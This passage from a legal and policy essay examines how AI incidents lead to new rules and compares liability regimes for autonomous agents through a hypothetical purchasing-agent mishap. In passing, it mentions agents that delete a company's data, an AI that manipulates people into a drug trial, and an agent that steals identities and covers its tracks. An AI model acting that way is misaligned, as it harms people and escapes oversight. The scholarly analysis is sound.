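4. Compare the reasons that officials gave with the bill's origins. California's legislative staff quoted the Air Canada ruling at length, but the sponsors of AB 316 were worried about children and social media, and hardly any legislator opposed the bill. The ruling supplied an example.

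The fourth check needs the most caution, because officials like to cite a memorable case even when they had made their decision before it happened. The documents also cannot show what would have happened to a draft without the incident. The market access rule, for example, might have stalled in a year without one.

Court rulings need a different test, which is whether another case would soon have raised the same question. CK's dispute over an Austrian phone contract came close to raising the question in the German SCHUFA case, and it reached the same court, which ruled 14 months after the SCHUFA judgment. Without SCHUFA, the judges would probably still have had to decide soon whether a score counts as a decision. Another case like the Singapore one was less likely, because two programs seldom trade at 250 times the market rate.

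A case can also prompt a bill that never becomes law. The German government responded to the SCHUFA ruling with a bill within two months, but the bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed.

### Why some shocks open the way for a rule

Political scientists have studied this pattern in other fields. John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that attract attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically, but policy does so only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem. The flash crash fits this account well because the SEC had a tool, legal power and few opponents. In Australia, the people willing to investigate Robodebt came to office only after an election.

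In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called such shocks focusing events, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful, and concluded that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska caused visible damage, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. According to Birkland, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less tangible effects, happened when politicians were already divided over nuclear power, and produced fewer concrete changes.

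The contrast suggests that the Hugging Face break-in may be a weak focusing event for Congress. It is not known to have injured anyone, and senators already disagree about whether restraining American companies would help China. The comparison is limited because Birkland studied disasters that the public could easily recognize. Robodebt harmed people through separate letters sent over four years, and it took lawsuits and an inquiry to show that they were parts of a single failure.

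Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. He thought events give campaigners better material for arguments they already wanted to make, which is almost exactly how the Air Canada case was used in California. He also questioned whether events hasten policies aimed at the real problem. Regulation SCI supports his doubt, because another broker could repeat Knight's mistakes without being subject to the rule.

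### Schauer's case against learning from cases

Lawyers in common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law through their rulings, have traditionally thought that a real dispute helps a judge write a good rule. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that it often makes the rule worse.

A rule covers many future disputes, so whoever writes it has to estimate what those disputes will look like. A judge makes that estimate while deciding one dispute, and may overestimate how common similar ones are, because people tend to think something is more common if it comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic). The judge also imagines other disputes by starting from this one, and its most striking features determine what the judge looks for in them. Because the judge has to decide the case as well, they will be tempted to choose whatever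 rule gives the right result for the people in court.

One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, a 1999 US Supreme Court case about expert witnesses. The expert blamed a defect for the failure of a bald tire that its owners had repaired badly several times. The justices responded with a rule suited to bogus experts, although they had no serious data on how common those were. Another example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued supporters of the civil rights movement for libel. The justices made it very hard for public officials to win libel cases, a rule that Schauer says no other country adopted in the next 40 years. He claims that the unusual facts produced the rule, not that it was wrong.

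He also does not expect later cases to correct the errors reliably. If a rule works 99% of the time and only the failures reach court, judges will think it worse than it is and keep changing it. Meanwhile, precedent protects some early mistakes.

Two of the rulings on machines show how this could happen. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit judges had only a browser-based agent before them when they decided who "accesses" a website, although many agents work differently. They used one of the remedies Schauer mentions and reduced the danger by refusing to create a general regime for AI agents. In the Quoine case, the Singapore judges looked to the programmer's state of mind, a test that suits the two programs in that dispute better than an agent built on a language model.

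### The replies from Rachlinski and Sherwin

Jeffrey Rachlinski accepted much of this in a reply in the same law review, *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, and added experiments. In one, people set compensation for the family of a pilot who survived a crash in the Yukon but died while walking to safety. Those who read that he had walked 99 miles wanted to award more than those who read that he had walked one mile, although his family's loss was the same.

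Another experiment bears more directly on lawmaking. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a defamation claim over a message posted online, which meant judging whether an internet bulletin board was like a newspaper. Some participants read that the defendant was a good person and others that he was a bad one. This changed both their verdicts and their answers to the general question about bulletin boards. If judges behave the same way, their sympathy for one party can affect the rule for everybody. Whether they do is uncertain, because Rachlinski relied on analogy and not on a test of judges making precedents.

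He added that trials focus on individuals, and that people tend to put too much weight on a person's character and too little on the situation. This plausibly explains part of the Tempe case. The prosecutor focused on what the safety driver had done, which drew attention away from Uber's decision to put one person in each car. But the driver was watching television, so her conviction was not simply a result of this bias.

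Rachlinski nevertheless rejected the conclusion that lawmakers do better without cases. Appeal judges are further from the emotional testimony than trial judges, and courts of equal rank can disagree, which lets lawyers compare their answers. Such a comparison has already begun with the Munich and Berlin rulings on Google's summaries. Legislators can see wider consequences and trade-offs, but their mistakes last until they return to the subject, and they can fail to imagine how people will use a law. One of Rachlinski's examples is RICO, which Congress wrote to fight the Mafia but litigants have since used in many other disputes.

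California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same weakness, because its threshold for harm was too high to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators would have seen the gap if they had had a real case to consider. Schauer concedes that legislatures also write laws around a single victim. He cites Megan's Law, which is named after a murdered child and requires officials to notify neighborhoods about sex offenders.

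In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Emily Sherwin, another law professor, agreed with Schauer about the risks but thought his verdict on the common law too severe. She thought courts could learn over time. Among the cases here, the best evidence for her view is modest rulings followed by more cases, such as the Austrian dispute that resolved what the SCHUFA judgment had left open. This process works less well when defendants settle the follow-up cases, because judges then see only the ones that remain.

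### The incidents that nobody remembers

Famous cases are a poor sample because cases that changed the law are more likely to be remembered. Suppose that 1,000 people complain about machines' decisions and ten of the complaints lead to a new rule. If journalists keep mentioning all ten but only five of the other 990, readers will know of 15 cases and conclude that two-thirds of them changed the law, although the true rate was 1%. Robodebt is a small real example. Many Australians know Deanna Amato's name, but few could name anyone behind the 29 or so earlier tribunal decisions that rejected the same kind of debt and changed nothing.

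Incident databases should offer a better sample, because their editors also record failures that led to no legal change. As of April 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The totals differ so much partly because the OECD uses language models to sort news stories.

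*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, counts 411 separate lawsuits over generative or frontier AI in a George Washington University database. Dividing that number by the number of incidents would not show how often an incident changes the law, because many incidents lead to no lawsuit, some lawsuits concern copyright and not an incident, and a filed lawsuit may not lead to a ruling.

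*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines the responses to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three databases. Each entry was represented by one news article, and a language model extracted and classified the responses that the article reported. The researchers excluded 2,803 entries, mostly because the article reported no response. Of the remaining entries, between 33.5% and 44.6%, depending on the database, mentioned a legal, regulatory or enforcement action. If the excluded entries are counted, the overall share falls to between 24% and 32%.

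That figure is far above the share of incidents that change the law. The category includes lawsuits that someone has only filed, investigations that may come to nothing, and arrests of criminals who used AI. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that the press reports lawsuits and fines more readily than a company's internal repairs. But their method can also undercount, because for the AI Incident Database they used the first report linked to each incident, which would miss a ruling that came years later. It would count the first news story about Moffatt's refund but not a statute passed in California.

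In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports from the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged a response in only 48 incidents, or 5%. The tag was meant for official statements that developers or deployers had volunteered, but only five of the 163 tagged reports fit that description. The others mostly recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or comments that companies had given to journalists.

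Knowing whom to blame did not make a response more likely. One organization was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer could be identified made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of them involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The victims had so little legal recourse that their parents organized, a 14-year-old student lobbied in Washington, New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

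Richards and colleagues stress that the database depends on English-language news and a few very active contributors, so their percentages do not describe AI harms in general. The tagging also began only in 2023. Neither study counts rulings or new rules. To count them, researchers would have to draw incidents at random and follow each for several years, because even the famous cases took a long time. Such a record could also answer Schauer's complaint by showing rulemakers the ordinary failures along with the vivid one. Lupo (2023) argues in *Risky Artificial Intelligence* for collecting and analyzing incident data so that regulation can adapt to it.

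### What was missing when nothing changed

Judging by the cases that changed little, an incident seems to need four things to change the law: an identifiable victim, a document that proves what the machine did, someone willing to sue, and a regulator with power over the defendant.

| Case | Identifiable victim | Document | Willing litigant | Regulator with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's early tribunal wins | Yes | Yes, but unpublished | Yes | No |
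| Uber's Tempe crash | Yes | Yes | No, the family settled | Yes, but it left the rules voluntary |
| Workday | Yes | No scores by age | Yes | Yes, but under orders to give such cases low priority |
| Replit and PocketOS | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Partly | Yes, but not the victim | Partly |

No item is essential in every case, since a powerful regulator can make up for the lack of a litigant, and a determined litigant can sometimes succeed without a regulator. The SEC changed trading rules after the flash crash although no victim had sued, and Benavides Leon's family and her boyfriend won a verdict against Tesla without needing a regulator. The PocketOS case had neither a regulator nor a litigant, although the company's founder could show exactly which command had destroyed his data.

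In the Workday case, Derek Mobley has been willing to sue since 2023 but still lacks data on applicants' ages, whereas Moffatt needed only a screenshot. Limited access to documents also helps explain why Robodebt's early tribunal wins had so little effect, since the tribunal did not publish its decisions.

A willing litigant also needs a claim that the defendant cannot easily end by paying or by reversing its decision. Uber paid Herzberg's family, Centrelink cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt, and Michigan withdrew its accusation against Grant Bauserman. Bauserman could continue because he was suing for damages, and Amato could continue because Centrelink still owed her interest.

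## Rival rules for who should pay when an autonomous agent does harm

A judge or legislature that takes up a dispute over an AI agent has to choose a rule for who pays. Scholars, campaigners and senators have proposed five main rules, and one small accident shows how they differ.

A firm that repairs coffee machines uses an AI agent, bought from a software developer, to keep its storeroom stocked. A manager tells the agent to restock water filters. The agent misreads a notice from the machines' manufacturer about a change of filter size and orders $40,000 of filters that fit none of the machines the firm repairs. It also sends the supplier an order file that damages the supplier's warehouse system, so the supplier pays for repairs and loses two days' sales.

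*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders it harms. The repair firm chose its agent, saved the wages of a purchasing clerk and signed a contract with the developer, while the supplier did none of this. The rival rules differ mainly in how they treat the supplier.

| Rule | The firm's $40,000 | The supplier's losses |
|---|---|---|
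| The deployer pays | The firm bears it | The firm pays |
| The developer pays for a defective product | The firm usually bears it | In the US, perhaps the developer; under the EU directive, nobody |
| The developer pays for extreme harm, even if careful | The firm bears it | Nobody, because the harm is too small |
| Whoever was careless pays | The firm bears it, unless its contract helps | The firm or the developer, if the supplier proves carelessness |
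| The agent pays from its own funds | The fund, if the firm may claim on it | The fund, until it runs out |

### The deployer pays, as for an employee

Under existing law, the firm almost certainly owes the supplier for the filters. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that American federal law does not invalidate a contract merely because software made it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have room to decide when to attribute an agent's action to a firm, but a firm that told its agent to buy filters has a weak defence unless the supplier had reason to notice the mistake.

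Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* for extending the same reasoning to harm. A company answers for the errors of the people it hires to write for it, and they see no reason to excuse it when it gives the work to a machine. Otherwise, employers would have a reason to replace staff with AI whose mistakes cost them nothing. Under this rule, the firm pays the supplier just as it would if a clerk had sent the file.

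Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold companies that use AI agents to an objective standard, one that ignores anybody's state of mind. Many rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, and AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company might otherwise avoid liability by handing a task to software. The standard would require at least as much care from an AI agent as from a person doing the same job. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law uses subjective standards mostly to protect human freedom, for example so that fear of prosecution does not silence innocent speakers, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. They would also hold the company responsible for training or supervising its agent carelessly.

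One objection is that the deployer may be blameless, since the repair firm cannot see inside the model. Another is that if deployers must pay for every error, some uses of AI will stop making commercial sense. Schneier and Sanders accept that second consequence, writing "We're OK with this outcome." They calculate that Google's search summaries, if wrong 10% of the time, would produce 16,000 errors a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search triggers a summary, but their argument does not depend on it. Their reply is stronger for Google, which builds its own model, than for the repair firm, which would pay for someone else's mistake and could recover little from a developer whose contract caps its liability.

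*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, raises another problem with the employee analogy. An employer is liable only for acts connected to the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, that rule would probably not cover the fraud. This problem does not arise for the repair firm, because the damaging file was part of the filter order.

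An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee did something wrong, such as acting carelessly, and it is hard to say what carelessness means for a model. A court could compare the agent with competent human purchasers, but if nearly all of them use the same model, the court would be comparing the model with itself. Ayres and Balkin's standard avoids some of this difficulty, because a court can ask what care a purchasing department owes its suppliers. The standard gives less guidance when no person has ever done the task.

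The Air Canada ruling fits this rule closely, but the PocketOS deletion does not, because the company that deployed the agent was also the victim.

### The developer pays for a defective product

Supporters of product liability would make the developer pay, because neither the firm nor the supplier wrote the agent's software. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a press release for the AI LEAD Act, compares an AI system to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The bill would class AI systems as products. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would create a federal claim against developers and deployers for harm to businesses as well as consumers, so the supplier could try to sue under it. The RISE Act would do nearly the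 reverse, giving some developers immunity if they met certain conditions. By August 2026 neither bill had advanced beyond its introduction.

The best argument for product liability is that victims often can't prove what went wrong. In 1944 California's Supreme Court ruled for a waitress who had sued a bottling company after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result and wrote separately that an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect, because she does not know how the factory works. The supplier knows even less about how the developer trained its model, but it may be able to show fault without knowing much about the training. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

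The supplier would still have to prove a defect, for example that the agent sent files without checking them and that a safer design was feasible. The firm's chances are worse because American courts generally treat a product that merely performs badly as a matter for the buyer's contract, and $40,000 of useless filters looks like that kind of loss.

Ramakrishnan objects that under product law, juries focus on the design of a finished thing, but developers discover most of a model's behavior through training and do not design it in detail. If the real fault was too little testing, asking about "an alternative design" will confuse the jury. If employees failed to watch for misuse, the product may not have been defective. The law professor Catherine Sharkey has answered that developers' choices about cleaning data and testing models can support a product claim. This answers the objection about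 testing, but product liability still covers only what a company has sold or distributed.

*Acting with AI* would apply product liability when an agent works like a bounded instrument and a defect in it causes the harm, but not when people and the agent have planned a long task together. The repair firm's agent is near the boundary because it had one narrow job but chose the goods, the quantity and the file format. The European think tank interface also favors classifying agents by their autonomy before deciding who is liable.

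The Tesla verdict fits this rule, but the Hugging Face break-in does not, because OpenAI was testing the agents itself and had not sold them to anyone.

### Europe's new directive and the one it abandoned

The European Union has already chosen product liability for some of these harms. Its revised directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The directive's preamble treats a substantially updated program as a new product from the day of the update, so an older agent will come under the new rules once its developer substantially updates it after the cutoff.

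The directive removes several obstacles for an injured person:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.
- A contract cannot exclude the developer's liability.

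None of this helps the firm or the supplier, because only human beings can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. If the agent's file had wiped out a private seller's family photographs, she could have claimed the cost of restoring them, but a warehouse company cannot claim for stock records that the file destroys.

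In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed another directive, on AI liability, which companies could have used too. It would have made some fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, without creating a new ground of liability. If the supplier showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the agent's output had caused the damage, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the output. For an ordinary purchasing agent, which is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

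The supplier therefore has to rely on whichever national law applies. German law, for example, generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while French law has no such general bar. The withdrawn proposal would not have removed that difference. Its withdrawal leaves a gap in the rules on proof, which affects businesses, people who lose only money, and anyone suing a careless deployer rather than a manufacturer.

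### The developer pays for extreme risks, even if careful

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares these developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. The law holds such people strictly liable because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous even when they take precautions.

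He thinks that courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If those techniques are inadequate, the victim goes uncompensated.

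Strict liability alone cannot deter a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the developer. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident was a near miss for such a disaster. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial after it fails to recruit them honestly. The company would compensate the injured participants and also pay for the risk of far worse harm that the episode revealed.

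Weil's method depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a developer can insure at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can spread the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe over them. If there are only ten, courts can spread at most $100 billion. Weil admits that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

A misread notice about filters doesn't suggest a risk of catastrophe, so the supplier gains nothing. It would also gain nothing under a bill summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The bill would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It exempts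 deployers and users, and it voids contracts that shift a developer's liability to them.

Weil also helped to draft a less dramatic rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, that could help the supplier. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals identities and covers its tracks, so no reasonable user would have noticed. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the victim proved that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The supplier could use this rule if a clerk who sent such a file would have been negligent and the firm had no reason to expect it. The bill would not cover the $40,000, because ordering the wrong filters is not a tort.

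Strict liability might also keep useful tools off the market. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer would pay for all the harm a model does but collect only some of the benefit. A tool that helps defenders find security flaws, for example, protects many people who never pay for it. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability, and that if they will not, society should want developers to slow down. His reply assumes that prices capture most of the benefit. He concedes that the market underprovides public goods such as safety research, and suggests subsidies and prizes for them.

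The Hugging Face break-in fits the near-miss theory best, because it did limited harm but revealed a much larger danger. Porcaro (2026) made this kind of argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published within days of OpenAI's admission. The Air Canada refund does not fit, because a mistake about a fare reveals no risk of disaster.

### Whoever was careless pays

Under negligence, the supplier would have to show that the firm or the developer failed to take reasonable care. For example, the firm may have let the agent send files to outsiders without a check, or the developer may never have tested the files the agent produced. If both took reasonable care, the supplier pays for its own repairs. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether this rule is adequate if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

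Defenders of the existing liability rules think the rules adapt well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools, with makers liable for defects and users for careless use. Ramakrishnan gives a more qualified defense. Negligence applies whether a company sells a model, gives it away or only tests it internally, and it lets a court weigh the good the model does, but he thinks it must change.

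Ramakrishnan's first proposed change concerns the American rule that negligence seldom covers purely financial loss. He imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the market. A listener who buys shares because of what the parrot said and loses money cannot sue the trader. Under the same rule, a consumer defrauded by a badly tested AI agent may have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would build on *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes designing agents to obey the laws that bind humans.

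This change would not help the supplier, since misreading a notice is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. The supplier's claim depends on what the file damaged. If the file broke a machine, the supplier suffered property damage and can usually claim the resulting lost sales too. If it only scrambled the stock records, the supplier could recover everything or nothing depending on whether the court treats data as property, and American courts have disagreed about that.

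Ramakrishnan's other change would help more. When a model plainly malfunctions, he would let a jury find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. An order file that disables the customer's supplier seems likely to qualify. The developer could still defend itself by proving how carefully it had tested the agent, a defense that strict liability would not allow.

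Foreseeability is another obstacle, because a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the particular error. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) replies that developers chose to build systems whose reasoning is hard to follow, often because such systems perform better. He proposes that courts ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. He limits the proposal to personal injury, such as the death of a heart patient whose surgery an AI scheduler wrongly postpones, so it would not cover either loss in the filter case.

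*Operational Agency* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the user can point to a lawful instruction and the developer to a general-purpose tool, so that neither appears to be at fault. One of its examples, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, is not ideal because Cruise both built and operated the car, and the injured woman received a settlement. The worry is more serious for the supplier, which would face two companies, each with an incentive to blame the other.

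Ramakrishnan also sees a problem with any rule that makes developers pay. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that a claimant can use against it, so fear of lawsuits may discourage research that society needs. He therefore wants independent experts or government bodies to check models before release, whatever the courts do afterward.

Mr. Liang's case in Hangzhou fits a negligence rule, because the company proved it had taken precautions and paid nothing. Robodebt does not fit, because the debts lacked legal authority and would have been invalid however carefully anyone had calculated them.

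### The agent pays

A more radical rule would make the agent itself liable for the harm, which would require it to have money and perhaps a legal status of its own. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade on blockchains, suggests that each agent deposit cryptocurrency as collateral. The money would be set aside before any accident, so the supplier would not have to work out whether the firm or the developer was at fault.

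But the deposit may be far too small. If the agent holds $10,000, the supplier may claim all of it before the firm can claim anything. Companies would also have a reason to run their riskiest tasks through poorly funded agents, just as some now use subsidiaries with few assets. *The Agent Economy* therefore recommends that the person or company behind the agent bear full liability at first, with insurance and deposits taking over gradually. This answers the objection by relying on ordinary liability until those other sources hold enough money.

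In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) examines whether some future systems should have a legal status like a company's, or a legal identity in their own right. One reason it gives for considering this is the "responsibility gap", in which a highly autonomous object causes harm but cannot be liable for it.

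In a new paper introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan draws on history to conclude that legal personhood for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons have existed for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal personhood, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) agree that personhood is unnecessary, because courts can achieve what its advocates want by attributing an agent's conduct to a company.

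Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade its government bodies to recognize AI as a legal person in 2024. A company can still set aside a deposit for its agent's mistakes under these laws, since a bank can hold the money in the company's name. A Senate bill by Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would require large platforms to accept certain AI agents as users' authorized representatives without making the agents legal persons. The companies that provide these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission.

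None of the earlier cases fits this rule, because a person, company or government made every payment. The Hangzhou court rejected the rule by holding that the chatbot was not a legal person.

### What insurers will cover

These rules work only if the liable party can pay, and insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. Most older business policies do not mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. If the repair firm's policy included the broadest of these clauses and the agent ran on a language model, the insurer could refuse the supplier's claim.

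The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with a clause for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims based on the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, which would include a supplier's use as well as the policyholder's. AIG also filed AI exclusions with state regulators but said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

Even a policy without these clauses may not help. The standard American general liability form covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data, so it would not cover the supplier's scrambled records. A cyber policy is more likely to cover them. Ordinary liability policies also do not reimburse a firm for the wrong filters it bought.

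Other insurers do cover AI errors. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how often the tool errs and pays only if the tool later errs more often, so a single mistake is not enough to trigger the policy. If the repair firm's agent had always misread one notice in a hundred, the policy might not cover the loss from one such error. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, offers cover for AI agents that pass its audit.

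In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, even if it made AI safer, by greatly raising what they pay to insure against injury. This is a stronger objection to making developers pay for every small accident than to Weil's plan for rare disasters, which victims themselves can hardly insure against.

Some agents may have no developer worth suing. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article in a magazine for actuaries, opens with OpenClaw, an Austrian programmer's free agent that can read a user's email and run commands on the user's computer. The EU's product liability directive exempts free, open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. If the repair firm had used such an agent, the supplier would probably have had to seek compensation from the firm.

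The supplier's own cyber or business interruption policy might pay before the law settles who is liable, and the insurer could then sue the firm or the developer to recover the money. The supplier may not find it worth suing over repairs to one warehouse system, but an insurer with hundreds of similar claims would have a reason to bring a test case.
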